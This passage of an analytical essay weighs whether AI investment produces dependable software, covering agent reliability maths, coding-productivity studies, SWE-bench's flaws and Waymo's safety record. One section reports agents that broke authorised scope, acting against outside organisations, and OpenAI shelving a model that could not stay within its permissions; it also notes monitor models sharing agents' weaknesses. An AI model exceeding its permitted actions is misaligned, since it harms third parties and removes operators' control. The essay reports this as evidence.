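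Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, but they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach the accuracy they require. They acknowledge that a straight line through their own reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they don't expect the trend to stay linear. The two forecasts give the same number of years but rest on quite different assumptions, so their agreement is no reason to believe either. The horizons do show that the Princeton scores can improve slowly while the length of task that agents complete four times out of five grows rapidly.

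### Retries, checkers and reviewers

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. The internet, for example, delivers files intact over connections that lose data, because the receiving computer can detect a missing piece and request it again. The same approach could turn unreliable agents into usable software by using test-time compute.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and its errors are independent, so that failing once makes it no more likely to fail again. If a perfect checker rejects every wrong result, three attempts produce at least one success with probability

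1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

Without a checker, three agents could vote. The majority would be right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

and five agents would raise this to 99.1%. Each additional attempt costs about as much as the previous one, but with a perfect checker each cuts the remaining failures to a tenth. Few other ways of spending money on computing have such a good return.

Both calculations become much less favourable if the errors are correlated. Suppose the agent still averages 90% but always fails 5% of tasks because it badly misunderstands them. On the other 95% it succeeds about 94.7% of the time. Three attempts with a perfect checker then succeed on 95% of tasks, and more attempts cannot improve on that. A vote would also produce the wrong answer on the remaining 5%. Using a different model may help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same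 text. Rabanser and colleagues list correlated failures as an open research problem and note that a model used to monitor an agent may share its weaknesses.

An imperfect checker sets a limit even when the errors are independent. If it accepts every correct result but also accepts one wrong result in ten, each attempt ends in one of three ways: a correct result (90%), an accepted mistake (1%) or a rejection and another attempt (9%). Among the results that it eventually accepts,

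0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 98.9%

are correct, however many retries the company can afford. A better checker would help more than additional attempts.

An agent that fails at random scores badly on outcome consistency but can benefit from retries, while one that always fails the same tasks scores well but gains nothing from them. Researchers measure the difference by comparing the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds with the chance that all k do. For an agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, these are 99.999% and 59% after five attempts. A customer who cannot check the results gets reliability closer to the lower figure, while one with a good checker can approach the higher one. Princeton researchers report a substantial gap between the two for every model they tested, so there is considerable room for checkers to improve results.

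Retries also don't help once an action has taken effect. A program can test ten versions of a piece of code and discard nine, but it cannot discard refunds it has already sent. Retrying works best in the same fields as reinforcement learning, where a computer can easily check results before anything depends on them.

Elsewhere, a person has to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes someone an hour, checking takes 15 minutes, and the agent is right 90% of the time. If the person redoes every failed task, the average time per task is 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 minutes, a saving of nearly two-thirds. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 56 minutes and the agent is hardly worth using. Rabanser and colleagues think human review explains how coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. This is a real benefit, and some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue must come from it. But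 software that someone must check every time is not usable in the argument's sense.

### Staying within authorised scope

Most agent benchmarks record whether the agent completed the task, but they can miss whether it stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the actions and systems its operator has allowed it to use. An agent that repairs a customer's booking by changing someone else's has completed the request, but a dependable employee would consider that a failure. For agents that act on outside systems, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore adds recoverability (undoing an agent's mistakes) and governability (keeping the agent under control) to the four Princeton dimensions.

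In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a leading model planned for October, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations.

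An agent with a high average score can still break rules often. The best compliance score in the Princeton tracker is 0.99, on tasks much more limited than those companies would give to Astra. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 requests a day would break a rule on about ten of them. Running several copies of the agent would not help if they all tended to break the same rules, and retrying would not undo an action already taken on someone else's computer.

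Operators can use conventional software to restrict an agent's permissions, so that it cannot open an account or send a payment without approval. This is probably the most dependable protection available, but it involves the same difficulty that the FAA's programmers could not overcome. Someone must specify in advance what the agent may do, in enough detail to cover cases nobody has thought of. Tight permissions also reduce the range of tasks the agent can do, and that range was what made it attractive.

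In the week before the Journal's report, OpenAI announced that it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2, and the Journal's sources later blamed the model's weak reception for OpenAI's stalled revenue.

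OpenAI paid to train GPT-6.1, a highly capable model, and then judged it unfit for public use. That decision supports the sceptic's second premise better than a low benchmark score would. It is weaker evidence against the whole-budget claim, because the same budget also funds research into safeguards.

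## AI-written software: more code, how much more usable software

Agents' unreliability is less of a problem when they write software. Someone has to check every refund an agent sends, but a developer can check a program once and other people can then run it thousands of times. An agent too erratic to work unsupervised could therefore still produce usable software, provided its code gets through the stages between writing and use.

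AI has increased the output of the early stages of software development far more than that of the later ones. Developers keep a project's code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. A developer saves a batch of changes as a commit, then opens a pull request to propose adding one or more commits to the project. A colleague normally reviews the request, then merges it or asks for changes. From time to time the project publishes a numbered version, called a release, for its users.

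### How much of the code AI writes

AI companies usually describe their progress as a share of code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economics paper, cites two early examples. By October 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In September 2025, Dario Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of the code at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the share at over 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

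Both companies sell coding tools and measured these shares themselves. Even an accurate share is weak evidence of increased output. If a developer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 and has Claude write the other 80, Claude's share is 80% but the total hasn't changed.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024, but had raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%. Experienced developers gained, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. These figures predate most of the coding agents now in use.

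Agents have since produced much more code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 225.8 million commits and pull requests by agents on public GitHub up to 1 December 2026. The August edition counted 136.1 million, so about 40% of the total appeared in the last 95 days, if the tracker's coverage stayed the same. The total is only a rough guide, because it mixes large and small units of work and nobody has independently checked it.

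### Whether AI makes developers faster

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

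That result is out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). It estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

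METR considers both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI would save half of all developers 40% of their time and the rest nothing, so that the true average is 20%. If four-fifths of those who would benefit refuse to join, only one participant in six benefits, and the trial would measure a saving of about 7%. METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

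Asking developers directly avoids this problem but introduces a worse one, because developers can misjudge their own productivity. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* cites a late-2025 survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% gain in productivity. They may be right, but METR's first group also reported a gain, even though they had become slower.

### SWE-bench and the trouble with tests

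For several years, the most quoted measure of AI programming was SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2023. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives the code from before a real fix, along with the users' description of the bug, and must write a patch. The model succeeds if its patch passes both the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the tests that should pass before and after.

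The best model in the original study solved about 2% of the problems. OpenAI published a cleaner set of 500, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Leading models solved 40% to 52% of it in early 2025, and that November Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These scores became hard to interpret. The original repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 showing that leading models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the full set was flawed. By September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

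The two faults make each other worse. A test may require a particular function name that is missing from the description. A model that has memorized the original repair will use that name and pass, while a different but correct repair will fail. Among the highest-scoring models, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. It attributes them to the way open-source projects work. Contributors often settle details in long discussions, and they write tests to confirm one specific change rather than to recognise every acceptable solution.

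Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR divided the models' results by that figure. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%.

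Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches broke other code or didn't fix the fault, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

This doesn't mean that half of the patches were worthless, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. The comparison still helps explain how models could solve half of SWE-bench Verified in early 2025 while experienced developers worked more slowly with them.

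Good tests can make very large jobs possible. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was ported to the programming language Rust in 11 days. The port covered 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day, far more than a team could write by hand. Porting suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and developers can run the same tests on both. The developers didn't have to settle requirements, which the FAA's programmers had failed to do. But the speed of the port doesn't show that users benefit, which they do only if the new version is faster, safer or easier to maintain.

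### A company that doubled its output

Merged changes are better evidence of useful work than test scores, since someone at the company has agreed to keep them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months with the help of AI.

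The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, including engineers who produced nothing that month, rose by a factor of 2.31.

AI was probably not responsible for all of this. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted the tools, and the gain grew as they used them more. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated average gain from adoption ranges from 14% to 42%, and one of the lower estimates is not statistically significant.

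He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. A public target can tempt developers to game it, for instance by splitting one change into several, but that would have made pull requests smaller. The extra work included new features and bug fixes, not just routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. If the tool caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in Claude Code fees. That is cheap compared with an engineer's salary, but the figure excludes spending on Cursor, the other main tool, and the time colleagues spent on reviews.

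Code review came under the most strain. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and a reviewer wrote a comment on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is reassuring but limited evidence. Reverts per developer still rose by about 40%, and counting reverts misses faults that nobody has noticed or that someone fixed with a new change. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work, and the data cannot show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

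He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company should expect, because the company they studied put no limit on spending for AI tools, had many new repositories and pushed its staff hard to use AI. AI adoption raised output by an estimated 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which was not statistically significant.

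### From lines of code to releases

Merging twice as many code changes doesn't necessarily give a company's customers twice as much software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to software releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, which made the comparison group less likely to include people whose AI use went undetected.

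They examined autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone and deliver a finished pull request. The table shows the percentage increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
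| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 66 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 31 |

The study's headline figures, a rise of 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases, come from adding estimates from different groups of developers, some from 2022 and others from 2025. No single group therefore showed the full increase.

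The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, which gives great weight to people who had written little code before. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 20 to 30, the average increase is 125%, but their combined output rises by only 57%. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%.

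The estimate for releases is the least certain. It covers only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample and anyone whose first release came later. Supervised use of Claude Code raised releases by 29%, but the estimated effects of GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Releases rose much less than code for every tool with an estimate.

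Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. If one stage's output grows by a factor G and people do no more work than before, the next stage grows by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The two constants and the power of 3 come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula predicts rises of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases, all close to the observed figures. If the supply of code were unlimited, G⁻³ would be zero at the first step, but releases would still rise by only about 9.5%. On this model, autocomplete already produced almost all the benefit that faster typing could bring.

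The model is very simple, and a formula fitted to five numbers can easily match them. Supervised agents also increased the numbers of files, commits and pull requests well beyond the model's forecasts, probably because these agents help with later stages as well as with writing code. If so, the 9.5% limit applies only to tools that only supply more code.

### New apps and the people who use them

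In September 2025, the programmer Mike Judge made the sceptic's argument by looking at how much software was being released, in an essay called *Where's the Shovelware?* Shovelware is cheap software that publishers turn out in bulk. Judge reasoned that if AI had made developers several times as productive, the market should be full of it. He looked at counts of new apps, games, websites and GitHub projects, and found no sign of a surge.

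Newer counts have made his account out of date. Demirer and colleagues report that developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, but about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New Android apps fell to about 42,000 a month in January 2025 and have since recovered to about 60,000, half the number in mid-2020. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

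Total use of these new apps has not increased. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads (or ratings, for Apple) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Android and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

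Demirer and colleagues infer that the extra apps did not help people find software that suited them better. That may be too strong, because the number of apps with an audience can grow even as their share of new apps shrinks. For example, if 21% of 50,000 new apps reach ten ratings, that is 10,500 apps, but if 14% of 100,000 do, that is 14,000. More apps may have found small audiences even though total use did not grow.

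App stores also leave out much of the relevant software. Companies write a great deal of software for their own staff, and people can now have an agent write a small tool that they never publish. Counts of new apps also exclude improvements to established programs, which most people use far more than new ones. Three months is too short to tell whether people will keep using a program for real work. The evidence supports the sceptic's claim that a surge of new apps brought no visible surge in use, but it doesn't show that AI-written code generally goes unused.

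### Which bottlenecks better models could remove

Researchers disagree about whether better models will close the gap between code and use. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest users of Claude Code and found that their output rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The researchers attribute the rise to the better model. In another study, He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but they could not separate this from the effect of new models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. This is a good reason to treat the Opus 4.5 result with caution, since any increase in the same months could look like the effect of a better model.

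Review is probably the bottleneck that better models could ease most. Developers now often cope by reviewing less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable use of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower when AI use was detectable. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% before agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%.

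Code from a model that made fewer mistakes would need less review, and a model that explained its changes well would make review quicker. Better automated reviewers would also help, although they can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. People will also need evidence that a new model's code needs less review. They can get this quickly for a web page, but it takes longer for payroll software that must handle the end of a tax year.

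Integration means making new code work with everything around it. Agents already help with this, as the rise in pull requests suggests, but the small gains in older repositories show that much of the work remains. Some of the difficulty is technical, and a model that can read millions of lines of code and run all the tests should reduce it. The rest comes from facts that nobody wrote down, such as which customer depends on an odd feature, and even a better model would have to get those from someone who knows them.

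Brooks would have called deciding what to build an essential difficulty. Models can help by producing a working prototype in an afternoon, so that customers discover what they want before the company has spent much money. When two departments disagree about how a system should work, the company could let a model decide, but that would settle the disagreement only if both departments accepted the decision.

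Better models help least with demand. Even an excellent app has to compete for its users' limited time, and people have to hear about it before they can try it. Demand is less of a limit inside companies, where a useful program may have only five users, all of whom its developer already knows. Better models might therefore produce a lot of valuable software that never appears in an app store.

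## Driverless cars: from demonstration to dependable service

Driverless cars are one of the clearest cases of heavy spending that did produce usable software. Passengers in cars from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, can read or sleep without monitoring the driving. But Waymo took much longer to reach this point than early demonstrations suggested, and its cars still work only in certain places.

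### From a desert race to a taxi service

DARPA had paid for robotic vehicles in the 1980s under Strategic Computing. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a 142-mile desert course, but none got further than about 7 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a race through mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009.

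In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use the company's driverless cars within five years. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, states that by 2015 the cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes. Trained drivers sat behind the wheel for almost all of this testing. The project became Waymo in 2016 and opened a service with no driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. In February 2023 it reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023).

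Waymo then grew rapidly, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to company figures cited in *Waymo*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr. The service covered 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 by the end of October. That September it completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But Waymo is still small. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber completed about 900 times as many trips worldwide.

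Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed $5 billion in October. With about $11 billion from three earlier rounds, the total since 2020 is roughly $32 billion, excluding what Google spent in the project's first decade. Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Waymo, but the division that includes Waymo, an internet provider and other ventures had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) points out that this is a loss of $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. Hubbard adds that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives carry no passenger. The service is dependable, but investors don't yet know whether it will repay them.

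### Cruise and Tesla

General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, because its software had not detected that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

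Cruise had used much the same kinds of sensors and maps as Waymo and had a budget in the billions, so equipment and money were evidently not enough. But General Motors also blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition for its decision, so the decision does not prove that Cruise's engineers could never have made the software dependable.

Tesla's approach is much closer to Sutton's bitter lesson. It uses cameras and neural networks trained on driving data from customers' cars, without Waymo's laser sensors and detailed maps. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin only in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and Musk said in January 2026 that some cars had begun driving without one. In March, according to Liberal.gr, Tesla still lacked the permits for fully driverless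 operation in California. If Tesla eventually matches Waymo's record, data and compute will have replaced a lot of expensive equipment, but so far Waymo is well ahead.

### What Waymo needed besides compute

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses, whereas a camera-based system must infer how far away an object is. Waymo also maps an area in detail before it opens a service there, so the software starts with the expected positions of lanes and traffic lights and can focus on detecting what has changed.

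A car facing an unusual scene can contact a person for more information while the software keeps driving. This arrangement, called remote assistance, needs far fewer people than putting a driver in every car. It works only if the software recognises that it needs help, which AI agents often failed to do in the Princeton tests.

Waymo was also free to start on the wide, dry streets of suburban Phoenix with safety drivers, then remove the drivers and add harder cities one at a time. The FAA never had this freedom with air traffic control, because its new system had to handle the full workload of every centre that adopted it. Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it against set criteria. It also maintains a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

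### Scaling within one domain

More compute helped too. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models at Waymo to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). They used data from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model took five seconds of a scene as input and predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. It produced their movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text.

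As with language models, loss fell as a power law in training compute plus a constant. With ten times the compute, the best model had about 4.3 times as many parameters and used 2.8 times as many training examples. For a given amount of compute, the best model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. The smaller size is convenient because a small model can run quickly on a computer in the car.

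Baniodeh and colleagues then let versions of the models drive in 30-second simulations. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell steadily as compute grew. This is good evidence for scaling within a domain, and better evidence than a fall in loss alone, because each model's actions affected the situations it then had to handle.

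The study has limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. Its compute budgets covered little more than a hundredfold range, too narrow to establish a law for driving failures. The loss curve was already bending, perhaps because the data ran short or the models received only a simplified description of each scene. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar curve in a different simulator, where a model that copied recorded drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's models also took as input a list of objects and their positions, which the car's sensors and other software had to supply. Scaling therefore improved one component of a system whose other parts people had designed by different means.

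### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

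| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
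| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear. In some of these, another driver hit the Waymo from behind, which even a perfect driver often couldn't prevent.

The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the reduction there is also 82%, so the adjustment cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

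The result for serious injuries depends on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo had about 3. With a count this small, the true average could plausibly be as high as 8.8, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. Waymo may also have missed some cases, because it counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that confirms it.

The comparison is also narrower than "safer than a human" in other ways. It excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The comparison also combines many versions of Waymo's software, so it cannot show how safe the current version is.

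Waymo's own researchers developed the method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version covering 56.7 million miles, and other researchers can check the crash counts against reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars. Waymo collaborated on that research, so it is only partly independent. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is still strong, because the differences are large and appear in both crash reports and liability claims.

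### How many miles would prove the cars don't kill more people?

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to compare them reliably. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far would be enough. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a driverless car had exactly that death rate, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be

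(1 − F)ⁿ

As with the FAA's limit on downtime, 95% confidence requires a clean record that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now has thousands of cars, so it would need about 16 months at its early 2026 figure of 4 million miles a week.

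By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost exactly the distance required if there were no deaths, but there had been one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Waymo was not to blame, but its other comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Counting this death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, more than Waymo had driven. The national death rate is also the wrong standard for a taxi that drives mainly on city streets, since it includes deaths involving motorcycles, lorries and rural highways.

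More precise claims require much more driving. If driverless cars had a death rate near the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Showing that their death rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at 4 million miles a week. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company could show that its injury rate is no worse than the human one by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo therefore has much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

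Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as a supplement to road testing. Engineers can replay a dangerous moment thousands of times with different speeds and positions, and can test new software on every known failure before cars use it on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

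But engineers can't count simulated miles directly towards the 275 million. To turn simulated crashes into a death rate, they must know how often each situation occurs and how real people would react, both of which they learn from real roads. A collection of human crashes also leaves out any mistake that only a computer would make.

### Recalls and repeated failures

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 caused by one such mistake. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, whom a human driver would probably have remembered. The junction looked clear, and the car drove forward into a collision.

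In November Waymo issued one recall over this fault and another over closed freeway lanes. Each covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A recall of this kind usually means a software update. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company still recorded eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California's regulator called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving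 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but the school district in Austin documented 19 times that Waymo's cars broke the rules around its buses. Waymo said it had fixed the software by November 2025. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after that, and in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

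Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents, and passing a stopped school bus usually causes none. Such failures therefore hardly affect its crash statistics, even though the cars are breaking rules meant to prevent rare disasters. They can also be more widespread than a human driver's mistake, because every car with the same software may make the same error. A software fix can reach the whole fleet quickly too, but engineers have to get it right.

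### A long delay and a narrow success

In 2017, ten years after the race through mock city streets, no member of the public could order a driverless taxi. Someone applying the argument's third premise then would have wrongly concluded that sufficient technology would have produced a service "by now". The delay came largely from the need to handle unusual situations and prove safety, which a successful demonstration had not settled.

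That doesn't mean every late technology will arrive. Waymo is the best-known survivor in a costly field. Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, two years later. A useful test of a delayed technology is whether independent measurements are improving. For Waymo, these were miles driven without a person at the wheel and injuries per mile.

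Waymo's success is weak evidence that companies can make general systems equally dependable. Its software does one job, in cities that the company has prepared for. Waymo can also count failures over millions of broadly similar miles, and people agree on what a crash is. An agent that might handle both tax returns and databases has no comparable unit of work, so its developers would have to find some other way to show that it was safe to leave unsupervised.
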